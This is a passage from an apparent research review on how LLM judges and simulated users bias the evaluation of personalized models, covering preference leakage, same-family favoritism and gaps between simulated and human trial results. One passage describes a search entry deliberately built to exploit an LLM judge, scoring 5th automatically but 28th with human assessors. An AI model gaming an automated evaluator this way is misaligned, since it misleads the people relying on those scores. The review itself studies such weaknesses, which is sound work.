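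The leakage score is a relative measure, but it can be converted to a difference in win rates. If there are no ties, it equals d/[4a(1 − a)], where d is the gap between the two judges' win rates for a student and a is the average of those rates. For evenly matched students this equals d, so a score of 18% means that changing the judge moves the win rate by about 18 percentage points, enough here to reverse the winner. For unequal students the score is larger than d.

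For the Mistral students, the average score over both benchmarks was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed a similar pattern. A score near zero could mean that neither judge favors its own student, or that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences. In the second case, both students could be exploiting a quirk the judges share, and the score wouldn't show it because it compares the judges only with each other. Li and colleagues also had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions. Measured against those people's choices, Gemini favored its own students most and Llama least.

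### How the effect changes with relatedness

The researchers then varied the relation between generator and judge, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation of judge to data source | Setup | Average leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash judge students of their own answers | 23.6% |
| Source derived from judge, same prompts | A student of the judge writes the data for a new student | 19.3% |
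| Source derived from judge, new prompts | As above, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judge | 2.8% |

Small differences between rows mean little, since rewording the judges' instructions alone moved one Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%. But the drop from the first three rows to the last two is large. The derived models are the most worrying case in practice, because a team could take its data from a small open model without knowing that it had learned from GPT-4o, then choose GPT-4o as an apparently independent judge. The score in the last row may be low partly because the older judges are weaker and their verdicts probably noisier.

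The way the student learned made as much difference as the choice of judge. The 23.6% figure is for students that imitated the generator's answers. In another condition, the students first learned from human-written examples, then produced pairs of answers themselves. The generator only chose between the answers in each pair, and the students were trained on those choices with DPO. The leakage score fell to 5.2%. A label recording which of two answers the generator preferred conveys less of its style than a full answer of hundreds of words. When the students only saw four of the generator's answers as examples in the prompt, the score was −2.7%.

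Leakage also rose steadily with the share of training data that came from the generator, and the researchers found no share small enough to avoid it. It was generally greater in smaller student models. It was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on subjective tasks such as writing, which suggests that personalization may be prone to it too.

To see what the judges were responding to, the researchers had another model rewrite the students' answers while keeping their content. The score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the style was removed, and to 9.8% when the formatting was removed. When asked, the judges could not tell which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier identified the right one of three teachers 82.4% of the time, so the answers do contain traces of their teacher.

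Instructing a judge to be impartial did not reduce its bias. On answers that people had already compared, GPT-4 wrongly favored models that had learned from it. The bias was 17.8 points without the instruction and 18.3 points with it. A correction estimated from similar held-out examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points.

The effect on public rankings seems smaller. AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models trained on GPT output an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did on another leaderboard. About 40 models appeared on both leaderboards.

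### Favoring relatives without shared training data

Part of what looks like leakage may arise because judges generally rate text from their own model family higher. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in four families of 2024 models, with no judge rating its own answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. All four families showed such a gap, averaging 6.7 percentage points, and controlling for human verdicts on the same answers did not shrink it.

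Their method compares different judges' support for the same answers, which removes the effect of differences in answer quality. Measured this way, Qwen and Yi, another of the families, both have a gap of 7.6 points. If we instead compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for rivals, Qwen would look highly biased and Yi almost unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

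The gap seems related to familiarity. On average, a judge assigned each word or word fragment about twice the probability when the answer came from its own family. Adjusting for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues point out that something else could make a text both predictable and well liked.

*CoEval* (2026) excludes judges made by the developer of the model under test. This prevents the effect Awuni and colleagues measured, but not preference leakage. For example, the rule allows a GPT judge to test a Qwen assistant that has learned from GPT-4o's choices. A sound rule has to cover the source of the training data too. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used one judge to train a system that ranks children's stories by cultural fit, and a judge from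 another family to test it. The second judge was also not used to choose settings, prompts or the final model. Without that precaution, a team can fit its system to the test judge through repeated selection, even if it never trains on that judge's labels.

Not every study finds a family effect. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on dental coaching examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. None of the five judges met the study's criterion for favoring its own family or the source of the data. The criterion required clear statistical evidence, and the test had 200 scenarios, so it could have missed a modest bias. Both models learned from the same source, whereas Li and colleagues could compare models trained on data from different teacher models. No dental hygiene expert has graded the answers.

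### Search engines that use the judge

Search engines are a more direct case, because a search engine can use the judge as one of its parts. In 2023, Faggioli and colleagues warned that a model that ranks documents and then judges its own ranking would get an inflated score, "possibly with perfect performance."

Their own pilot experiment was encouraging, though. GPT-3.5 re-judged the documents from 63 entries to a 2021 search competition. It agreed only moderately with human assessors about individual documents, with a kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.52 between two groups of people in a similar experiment. But its judgments ranked the entries in much the same order as the human ones did. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of entries in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.86 on the main measure.

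*Judging the Judges* found the same thing on a larger scale. Eight teams produced 42 sets of automatic judgments for a 2023 competition. Kappa between these sets and human labels ranged from 0.06 to 0.29, but τ between the system rankings based on them and those based on human labels ranged from 0.83 to 0.95. The set that best matched individual human labels was not the best at ranking systems. Errors on individual documents have little effect on a ranking if they affect all the systems about equally.

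That condition fails if some systems were built around the judge. None of the entries in the 2021 pilot had used GPT-3.5, so the pilot could not test for circularity. A 2024 competition did include entries that used a judge. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded from it that the judging tool Umbrela could replace human assessors, since τ was 0.89 across 75 entries. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz disputed this in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*. They pointed out that weak entries raise the correlation because they are easy to rank. Among the top 20 entries, τ was only 0.51.

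They also described two entries from Clarke's team. The team designed the first to exploit automatic judging. It used GPT-4o to grade documents from 15 preliminary searches and then compare the best ones in pairs, and it came 5th under automatic assessment but 28th under human assessment. The second used a language model to re-sort the results of the competition's standard system, which raised that system from 7th to 3rd under automatic assessment and from 9th to 4th under human assessment. Building a judge into a system can therefore raise its automatic score whether or not the system really improves.

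In the experiment described earlier, re-sorting every entry with Umbrela distorted the ranking most at the top. Clarke and Dietz report a τ of −0.40 among the top five entries, which means that Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about seven of the ten pairs. This figure is rough, since people had judged only 27 queries, but a researcher claiming to have the best system relies on the top of the ranking. The personalized equivalent would be a chatbot that writes several answers, lets a simulated Ruth choose one, and is then tested with the same simulated Ruth.

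*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of relatedness in search by using eight ranking programs from three families as judges. Each tended to give the highest scores to itself and its own family. Judges from two of the families also scored each other's programs above those of the third family, which generate written reasoning before giving a judgment. Human labels also put the third family lower, but this may be unfair because the assessors had not seen many of the documents it found.

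### Why another family may not be independent

If judges from different families share preferences, a test across families will miss them. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) demonstrates this by comparing an ideal ranking, with documents sorted by human labels, to seven rankings by language models, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. On a scale where 1 is best, the ideal ranking scored 0.892 under the human labels and the best language model scored 0.747. Under Gemini's judgments, they scored 0.864 and 0.947, and all seven language models scored above the ideal ranking. Only one of the seven used Gemini. The rest used T5 and FLAN models, which are older and quite different, although Google developed them too.

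The researchers also had Gemini rewrite the documents, and its scores did not rise. The shared preference therefore seems to be about which documents count as relevant, so checking only writing style would not have revealed it.

The developers of HumanLM, a user simulator, ran into a related problem when they considered training on synthetic data. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* (Wu and Khatua) reports training one model on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, with the same algorithm and computing power. The reward, which measured how closely a model's response resembled the one in the data, rose steadily on synthetic responses but barely changed on real ones. The synthetic results alone would have suggested that the algorithm worked.

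To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured how well Qwen3-8B, which had not seen either dataset, could predict responses to Reddit posts. GPT-4o-mini's responses were about as predictable as Qwen's own, while people's were less predictable and varied much more in predictability. Real commenters mocked the poster or analyzed how Reddit works, which the language models rarely did. Wu and Khatua suggest that language models from different developers converge on similar representations of the world. If so, training on synthetic text teaches a model to stay within a range that these models already share.

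Replacing GPT with Qwen as the test judge may therefore change less than a team would expect. If judges tend to reward predictable text, the output of a model trained on GPT's text will be predictable to Qwen too. The evidence for this is indirect. Narrow, repetitive responses are easier to imitate whether or not model families resemble each other, so the rising reward alone doesn't prove convergence. Wu and Khatua also limit their conclusion to their own case and think that more varied prompts might help. In the leakage experiments, replacing GPT-4o with Gemini moved a win rate by 18 points, so model families do differ.

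Using several judges from different families solves only part of the problem. When all nine models in the panel studied by Kohli agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right.

### What carries over to simulated users

Most of these judges assessed general quality or relevance without playing a persona. The results should carry over best to biases a judge shows under every persona, such as a preference for short answers or bullet points, because it can pass these on through persona-based labels just as it does through general ones.

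The size of the effect probably depends on who wrote the answers. In *FSPO*, models from several developers wrote them and a simulator chose between them. This resembles the condition in which Li and colleagues found 5.2% leakage, except that there the student models wrote their own answers. In PERSONA, GPT-4 wrote both answers in every pair, so a model trained on them also learns GPT-4's writing style. Neither of Li and colleagues' figures applies directly to PERSONA.

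The experiments don't measure errors about particular kinds of people. If GPT-4o and Gemini both reproduce the stereotype that retired nurses enjoy references to nursing, the leakage score would not reflect it. A written persona could reduce a judge's general bias by giving it something specific to check, or it could prompt every judge to apply the same stereotype.

Some 2026 studies of personas do vary the judge. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) examined how giving a model a persona changes its responses. The main judge belonged to the same family as the simulated user and one of the tested models, so the researchers had models from four families score the same 200 pairs of responses. Of the five effects discussed, two held across judges, one held only in direction, and two were specific to the main judge. All eight models tested followed instructions less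 accurately with a persona, as measured by a program without any judge.

*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) compared how closely simulated users and real people matched their written personas. A Gemini judge gave the simulated users 0.96 and the real people 0.89, a gap of 0.07. GPT-5.6 gave them 0.85 and 0.82, a gap of 0.03. The simulators were also Gemini models, so a bias toward familiar text could explain part of the Gemini judge's larger gap, though GPT-5.6 may use the scale differently. Both judges rated the simulated users as matching their personas more closely than real people did, which makes the simulated users unrealistic in that respect.

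Training with a model related to the test simulator did not help in the experiment by Phan and colleagues. When GPT-5.6 simulated the user in the test, agents trained with the related GPT-5.5 scored about 4 points lower than those trained with the researchers' own simulator. The average gap across all nine test simulators was slightly smaller.

Even researchers who know the risk find it hard to keep the simulator and judge separate. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for conversations with simulated people, requires the simulator, the judge and the model under test to come from different families, but its own experiments used Gemini 3.1 Pro as both simulator and main judge. They also substituted a DeepSeek model as judge to check for bias.

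None of these persona studies trained a model on one simulator's choices and then compared judges at each degree of relatedness to that simulator. Such an experiment could reuse the design of Li and colleagues, replacing the data generators with simulated users who choose between answers. It would also need verdicts from the people the personas describe. Without them, a small difference between judges could again mean either that the judges are unbiased or that they share a bias.

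## Trials with real people after training on simulated preferences

A few research teams have trained a personalized model on simulated users and then asked real people to judge it. If a team also reports a simulated score for the same model and task, the gap between that score and the human one is a rough measure of how much the simulator overrated the model.

### FSPO with simulated and real users

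*FSPO* trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the choices of invented users, then recruited 50 people through Prolific. Each participant picked the answer they preferred from two options for each of nine questions. The model used these choices as examples when answering 11 further questions, and the participant compared each of its answers with one from another model. The researchers had generated the answers in advance for every possible combination of choices.

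Participants preferred the personalized answer in 68.2% of comparisons with the base model, which was the same Llama model without the extra training. They preferred it in 72.3% of comparisons with a version fine-tuned on answers from the dataset.

The paper's summary reports these results as 70%, compared with 87% for simulated users. However, the 87% is an average over three tasks, including one, explaining things at a user's level of education, where the method won up to 97.8% of comparisons. The human trial used only the Roleplay task, on which simulated users preferred the model to the base model 82.6% of the time. The like-for-like gap between simulated and real users is therefore about 14 percentage points.

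This assumes that people saw the standard version of the method. A second version, which guesses the user's description before answering, had a 90.3% win rate with simulated users. If people saw that version, the gap would be 22 points. The paper labels the human results only "FSPO" and doesn't explicitly state which version produced them. The headline figure appears to include the stronger version's score, since the main results average 87% with that score and 85% with the standard version's.

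Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 82.6% win rate among simulated users corresponds to a lead of 1.56 points in the hidden score. The 68.2% win rate among real people corresponds to a lead of 0.76 points, about half as large.

### How strong the FSPO evidence is

Fifty people answering 11 questions each make 550 decisions, but it is unclear how many of these each win rate is based on. The reported p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if people had no preference, is 5.65 × 10⁻⁹. Roughly 250 to 275 independent decisions would give that value, so perhaps about 25 people judged each comparison. Another version of the paper mentions only 25 participants and gives a win rate of 71.2% over the base model.

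One person's 11 decisions are also not independent, since someone who likes the model's tone may choose it every time. A test that ignores this overstates how certain the result is. In the most extreme case, each person would count as a single decision. The margin of error on the 68.2% would then be 13 points with 50 people, which still leaves a clear preference for the model. With 25 people it would be 18 points, and the result would be borderline.

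A more serious problem is that the trial cannot separate personalization from general improvement. With simulated users, a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences, without personalization, beat the base model 72.4% of the time. More than two-thirds of the personalized model's gain over 50% could therefore have come from ordinary preference training. The trial's participants never compared the personalized model with this pooled model. The fine-tuned model they saw had learned from the dataset's answers, so training on such answers doesn't explain the 72.3%. But it had not been trained on comparisons between answers, and that training may improve a model for everyone.

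The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations by telling the base model to write about 250 words in plain paragraphs, as the personalized model did, and by making sure that competing answers presented the same number of viewpoints. People therefore can't have preferred the personalized answers just because they were shorter or had fewer bullet points. But these controls also meant that the trial didn't show how the personalized model compares with the base model's normal answers.

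The trial also closely resembled the training conditions. The researchers say they recruited participants evenly across genders and continents to match traits used to build the personas, although they write in an appendix that they did no filtering. They chose questions according to each participant's age group, gender and continent, and took both the questions and the pairs for labeling from the pipeline that had produced the training data. Most questions asked for recommendations, such as a good podcast. The researchers avoided the political and moral questions in PRISM, partly for ethical reasons, so the trial provides little evidence about disagreements over values. They call the study preliminary.

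### Why the training may have transferred

Even so, the trial is evidence that training on simulated preferences can help real people. The participants had contributed nothing to the training, yet they preferred the resulting model to two others. Training with simulated users does not always produce such a preference. In the 283-person study by Suh and colleagues, an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one.

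*FSPO* credits the diversity and consistency of its data. The idea of diversity comes from robotics, where engineers train a robot in many simulated environments with randomly varied properties. If the properties vary widely enough, the real world is just one more environment for the robot to adapt to. *FSPO* treats each user as an environment. Consistency matters because a model can learn to infer a user's tastes only if the user's choices follow some pattern. Otherwise, it may find shortcuts that don't work for new users.

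The method's use of real choices probably helped too. Each participant supplied nine examples of their own preferences, so the model didn't have to learn in advance what a retired nurse likes. It had to learn from simulated users how to use a few choices to produce a suitable answer, and that skill could transfer even if the simulated users' tastes were unrealistic.

The trial did not test these explanations, because people tried a model trained on only one version of the data. In simulated tests, using 10% of each user's preferences for training lowered the win rate from 82.6% to 70.1%, and giving the model one labelled pair instead of eight lowered it to 65.7%. These experiments varied the amount of data but not its diversity or consistency. Testing the researchers' account would require training models on less varied or less consistent data and having people compare them.

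### Reward factorization: what came from simulators and what from people

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, scores answers with a weighted sum of base reward functions. For the human trial, they took the base functions from simulated users and the weights from the participants.

The researchers defined seven attributes, such as length, formality and humor, each with two opposite traits. Each pair of traits from different attributes became a simulated user, 84 in total. GPT-4o played each user and chose between answers to 100 prompts. A small model then learned base functions that could account for all these choices.

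Next, 28 volunteers each compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. To learn as much as possible about a person's weights, an algorithm chose each of the first 15 comparisons by finding the pair of answers whose predicted outcome was most uncertain given the choices so far. In simulated tests, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

Participants didn't know that the other 15 comparisons were the test. In each, one answer was GPT-4o's ordinary reply. GPT-4o then wrote many revisions of that reply, each following randomly chosen traits, and the other answer was the revision that scored highest under the person's estimated reward function.

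The personalized answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. This interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent decisions, so the researchers probably allowed for differences between people. Some participants almost always preferred the personalized answer, while others were close to indifferent. The researchers suggest that their seven attributes may not have included what the indifferent group cared about. The participants were an unusual group, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering.

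With simulated users, the win rate was 83% after 10 choices and 85% after 20. These users were easy to satisfy because each had exactly two tastes, both among the seven attributes.

Learning the weights from the person removes some of the simulator's errors. If GPT-4o overestimates how much people like jokes, someone who dislikes them can still get a negative weight for humor. But the weights can't correct errors in the base functions, such as when GPT-4o counts puns as humor and the person enjoys only dry wit.

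The trial is also confounded because the personalized answer was always a revision of the ordinary one, and a revision may be better for everyone. The researchers could have checked this by showing participants revisions selected for somebody else. The FSPO trial also lacked this control.

Shenfeld and colleagues also report an 80.2% win rate on PRISM after 10 choices per user. PRISM contains real people's judgments, but this test instead used new choices that GPT-4o made while playing the participants from their profiles, so the result is another simulated score.

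### CollabLLM and other assistants

The largest success with people comes from an assistant trained to collaborate in general rather than to suit one person. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to account for how a reply affects the rest of a conversation. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward depended on the outcome, including task success, the amount of text, and a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was.

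In simulated document editing, the best version raised the assistant's interactivity score from 46 to 92 out of 100. This test was partly circular because GPT-4o-mini again played the user and the training reward had included engagement, though the researchers say Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the test judge.

They then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained assistant, 63.8% found it highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the base model. Average satisfaction was 17.6% higher, and people finished 10.4% faster. Some praised its questions for making them think of new things, but one complained about having to repeat information.

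The third assistant was the base model with instructions to ask more questions. In the simulated document task, it beat the plain base model on every measure, and its conversations were about 12% shorter. With people, it took about 6% longer than the base model, judging from the published times. One participant said it "asked me the same questions over and over." A simulated user doesn't get tired of answering questions, so the simulation could easily miss this problem.

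The human study by Suh and colleagues used similar writing tasks, and their unsuccessful assistant had also trained with a role-playing simulator. The outcomes may have differed because Wu and colleagues rewarded documents for resembling real published articles, so part of their reward did not depend on a model's judgment. But the studies also used different base models and different ways of collecting people's judgments, and no experiment has isolated the cause.

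*CollabBench* (2026) reports a much smaller trial, in which 15 people worked on household tasks with three versions of a Qwen model. The two versions trained to collaborate needed significantly fewer steps than the untrained one. Participants described the version trained without a reward for emotional responsiveness as efficient but cold. With about five people per task, the trial can detect only large effects.

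Some recent studies involve people but do not ask them about their own preferences. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained models on critiques from a language model and on replies from simulated students. Three volunteers then judged which answers suited preferences the researchers had assigned, such as "warm" or "concise". The win rates were 56.3% and 56.0%. As in PERSONA, the volunteers judged on behalf of an imaginary user.

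In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had language models infer facts about users from their past conversations and recruited annotators to check the results. The share of problematic inferences was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. For example, a model might conclude from one translation request that a user was learning French. When models used selected facts to personalize answers, people judged the result no better than a generic answer in 54.6% of cases, while language-model judges gave inflated scores. The study did not train these models on simulated users, but it suggests that a system developed on synthetic histories will do worse on real ones.

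### Simulated and human results compared

| Study and comparison | Simulated result | Result with people | Differences between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FSPO*, against the base model | 82.6% win rate | 68.2% win rate | Same task; people may have seen another version of the method |
| *FSPO*, against the fine-tuned model | No direct comparison | 72.3% win rate | – |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, against ordinary answers | 83% win rate after 10 choices, 85% after 20 | 67% win rate after 15 choices | Simulated users had only two tastes each |
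| Wu and colleagues, against the base model | Interactivity score rose from 46 to 92 | Share finding it highly engaging rose from 42.6% to 63.8% | Different measures and writing tasks |
| Suh and colleagues, basic role-player against untrained | Score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 | 50.6% win rate | Different measures; people did only writing tasks |

Where both results are win rates, the win rate with real people is 14 to 18 points lower than with simulated users. Other researchers can't use this gap to correct their own simulated scores, because it comes from two small trials and the assistant in the last row gained almost nothing with people despite a large simulated gain.

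The gap could also have causes other than simulator quirks. People choose less consistently than simulators, which pulls win rates toward 50%. If the FSPO participants had picked at random in 44% of comparisons and otherwise agreed with the simulated users, the win rate would also have been 68.2%. Excluding verdicts that changed with the order of the responses also raised the simulated score. Asking each person some questions twice would show how much of the gap comes from inconsistency.

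### Training on synthetic users, testing on real records

A cheaper approach is to test on data that real users have already produced. Parveen, Kang and colleagues did this at Amazon in *Accelerating Personalization Signal Learning via Synthetic Data*, using models that infer a user's interests from conversations with an assistant. They trained one model on conversations written for synthetic personas and another on real conversations with identifying details removed, then tested both on real conversations.

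The model trained on synthetic data scored 5 percentage points higher in precision (the share of inferred interests that were correct) and 8 points higher in recall (the share of actual interests it found). A language model helped score both measures. In a separate check, 115 users reviewed the interests the synthetic-data model had inferred about them and judged more than 85% to be accurate.

Synthetic data may have an advantage here because it covers more topics and comes with complete labels, while real conversations often leave a person's interests unclear. But the synthetic conversations were based partly on real usage, which may be part of why the training transferred. The researchers gave the model that wrote them examples of real requests, and matched the strength and tone of the expressed interests to statistics from the live product.

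The test concerns facts about users, not which answers they prefer. An assistant could correctly infer that Ruth worked as a nurse and still annoy her by mentioning it in every reply.

### Methods that never reached a trial

Researchers usually give people only the method that won in simulation, so a successful trial shows that people prefer that method to a baseline, but not that the simulator was right to rank it above the alternatives.

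Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with two other personalization methods, VPL and PAL, on simulated users. After 10 choices, the win rates over ordinary answers were 83% for PReF, 80% for VPL and 59% for PAL. The trial with real people tested only PReF, and they preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 67% of the time. If they would have preferred VPL's answers to GPT-4o's 72% of the time, the trial would still have looked like a success but would not have shown that VPL was better.

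The same applies to choices within a method. In simulation, the FSPO version that guesses the user's description beat the standard version by almost 8 points. Real people might not prefer it, because they could find the guess presumptuous or wrong. Wu and colleagues likewise compared four trained versions of their assistant in simulation, but reported human results for only one trained assistant.

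Published trials may also give too favorable a picture, since a team whose method fails with people has less reason to publish. Researchers rarely test a method with people if a simulator underrates it, so this error can persist even if every published trial succeeds.

The restaurant study by Shi and colleagues was a better test because people tried all six systems. None of the personalization trials described here had people try every system. Adding just the runner-up from the simulated tests would let people check at least one of the simulator's rankings.

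## The same evaluation run by people and by their simulators

Kirk and colleagues ran one experiment twice, first with 530 people and then with GPT-4o simulating each of them. Real and simulated participants compared the same four models under the same instructions. The results can therefore show whether a simulator ranks models as people do and whether it can predict what each person likes.

### The participants and the four models

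The training data came from PRISM, a dataset collected in late 2023. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, described themselves and their values and wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then talked to models and scored up to four answers to each opening message on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike most earlier preference datasets, PRISM records who gave each of its 68,371 scores. Each person gave about 46 scores on average, from five conversations.

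Kirk and colleagues compared four models based on Meta's Llama:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it.
- The prompted model read a description of the participant before each conversation. For some participants this was a few demographic facts, and for others it also included GPT-4o's summary of their PRISM preferences. Some participants got a larger version of Llama.
- The pooled model was the base model after DPO training on everyone's PRISM choices together.
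- The individual model learned from the same choices, but training also produced ten vectors for each participant.

The 530 participants returned in September 2025 and completed four rounds of conversation, covering a topic of their choice, something connected to their values, a controversial subject, and their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In each round they wrote one opening message, read answers from four models and picked a favorite. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. The models had anonymous labels and appeared in random order. None of these judgments were used in training, so they form a holdout set from real users.

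### What the participants preferred

| Model | Chosen for best first answer | Rating compared with base model (0–100 scale) | Weekly price people would pay, compared with base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Training on people's choices clearly helped, but the individual model scored only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one. That difference was statistically significant. The two models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first, and the difference in first-answer choices was borderline. The pooled model achieved about three-quarters of the individual model's gain over the base model without using any one person's data separately. The trial of *FSPO* had no pooled model for comparison.

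Individual training might work better with more data, since it is hard to learn much about a person's tastes from 46 scores. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may already adapt somewhat to individuals. People who ask about similar things may like similar answers, so the model can learn something about a person from their question.

Length explains part of the results. First answers averaged about 355 characters for the individual and pooled models, 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted model. Each extra 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 57%. After adjustment for length, the individual model still beat the base model, while the pooled model's lead shrank more than the individual model's. The prompted model no longer ranked significantly below the base model, so participants may have disliked its short answers more than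 its use of their personal details. Both trained models also flattered people more, and people rewarded this, though approval in a short test may not mean a model is good for someone in the long run.

### GPT-4o in the participants' place

To simulate a participant, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o the person's demographic details, self-description and statement about how AI should behave. In one condition, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations from a round and ranked the models. In another, it received only the topic instructions, held its own conversations with the four models and ranked them. In a variant of the second condition, the conversations began with the participant's real opening message.

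The researchers summarized the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists. Each model has a positive worth w, and the chance that someone ranks four models in the order a, b, c, d is

$$P(a \succ b \succ c \succ d) = \frac{w_a}{w_a+w_b+w_c+w_d} \cdot \frac{w_b}{w_b+w_c+w_d} \cdot \frac{w_c}{w_c+w_d}$$

The worths estimated from GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation with those estimated from people's rankings of 0.99 when GPT-4o read real conversations, 0.98 when it held its own conversations, and 0.95 when those conversations began with the real opening message.

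Agreement with individual people was much lower. The researchers measured it with Kendall's τ, as in the search-engine studies. Four models make six pairs, so

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Suppose Ruth ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and her simulator ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4. They agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random ones average 0.

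| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average τ | Pairs in the same order | Favorite model correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | about 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | about 79% | 68.8% |

The bottom row compares each person's ranking with the order implied by their ratings of the same conversations. People are not fully consistent, so it would be unfair to expect a τ of 1 from a simulator. The 0.57 in that row is a reasonable ceiling for GPT-4o when it read the same conversations. It is too high when GPT-4o held its own conversations, because a person might also have ranked the models differently after a second set of conversations.

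GPT-4o's predictions can also be compared with a fixed ranking that ignores the person. After the full conversations, the odds of a participant ranking a model first, relative to the base model, were 1.7 for the individual model, 1.6 for the pooled model and 0.8 for the prompted model. If these odds serve as the worths in the formula above, giving everyone the ranking individual, pooled, base, prompted would produce an average τ of about 0.22. This is a rough estimate, but it equals GPT-4o's result with the real conversations and is twice its result with its own conversations. Even with a detailed profile of each person, GPT-4o predicted full rankings no better than this fixed ranking based on average preferences. It was somewhat better at naming favorites. With the real conversations, it was right 40.1% of the time, while always naming the individual model would be right about a third of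 the time.

### How much the recovered ranking proves

These individual errors might not matter to a developer who only wants to know which model is best, since a simulator can rank models correctly without fitting individuals. GPT-4o did get some important comparisons right, and a team relying on it would have made the right decision about each. It ranked both models trained on people's choices above the base model. In both main conditions it also ranked the prompted model last, which a developer might not have expected.

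The high correlations are less impressive than they look, because they cover only four models, with some large gaps between their scores. A simulator that matched people's average ratings exactly, except that it swapped the scores of the individual and pooled models, would still have a correlation of 0.96 with people.

When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it reversed these two models. When it began with the participant's opening message, it reversed the base and prompted models. It ranked all four correctly only when it held its own conversations from the start, but its agreement with individuals was then just 0.11. People's own rankings did not clearly separate the top two models, so a simulator could easily reverse them by chance. But researchers compare individual and pooled models to find out whether personalization is worthwhile, and a roughly accurate simulator cannot answer that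 if the true difference is one or two points.

Ranking the models by the length of their first answers would also put the two trained models on top, the base model third and the prompted model last. Length affected GPT-4o's preferences about as much as people's, so part of their agreement may come from a shared preference for longer answers. This similarity is real, but it would not help in comparing two personalized models whose answers are equally long.

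A more basic limitation is that none of the four models had learned from GPT-4o's choices. The pooled and individual models learned from people, so their training had not pushed them toward GPT-4o's quirks. The closest connection was that GPT-4o had written some of the prompted model's summaries, but that model did not rank high. The early pilot where GPT-3.5 ranked search engines had the same limitation.

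To test circularity directly, researchers could train a fifth model on the choices GPT-4o makes when simulating these participants, then have both GPT-4o and the participants compare all five models. If GPT-4o ranked the new model first and the participants did not, the difference would measure how much the circular test overstates the new model's quality. Without such a model, the correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 apply only to models that were not trained on the simulator's choices.

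### The simulated participants' quirks

The largest quirk was position bias. With the models in random order, each position should hold the top-ranked model 25% of the time.

| Position | People | GPT-4o, reading real conversations | GPT-4o, after its own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

GPT-4o showed this bias despite instructions to ignore the order of the assistants. Random ordering spreads the effect evenly over the four models, so the overall ranking can be accurate even when many individual rankings depend heavily on position. In a study that always listed the personalized model first, the same bias would look like a strong preference for personalization.

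The simulated users also talked differently. An automated grader scored their messages and those of the real participants from 1 to 10.

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and unwarranted agreement | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Naturalness, such as informality and small mistakes | 7.28 | 2.27 |
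| Restating the persona | 1.36 | 3.62 |

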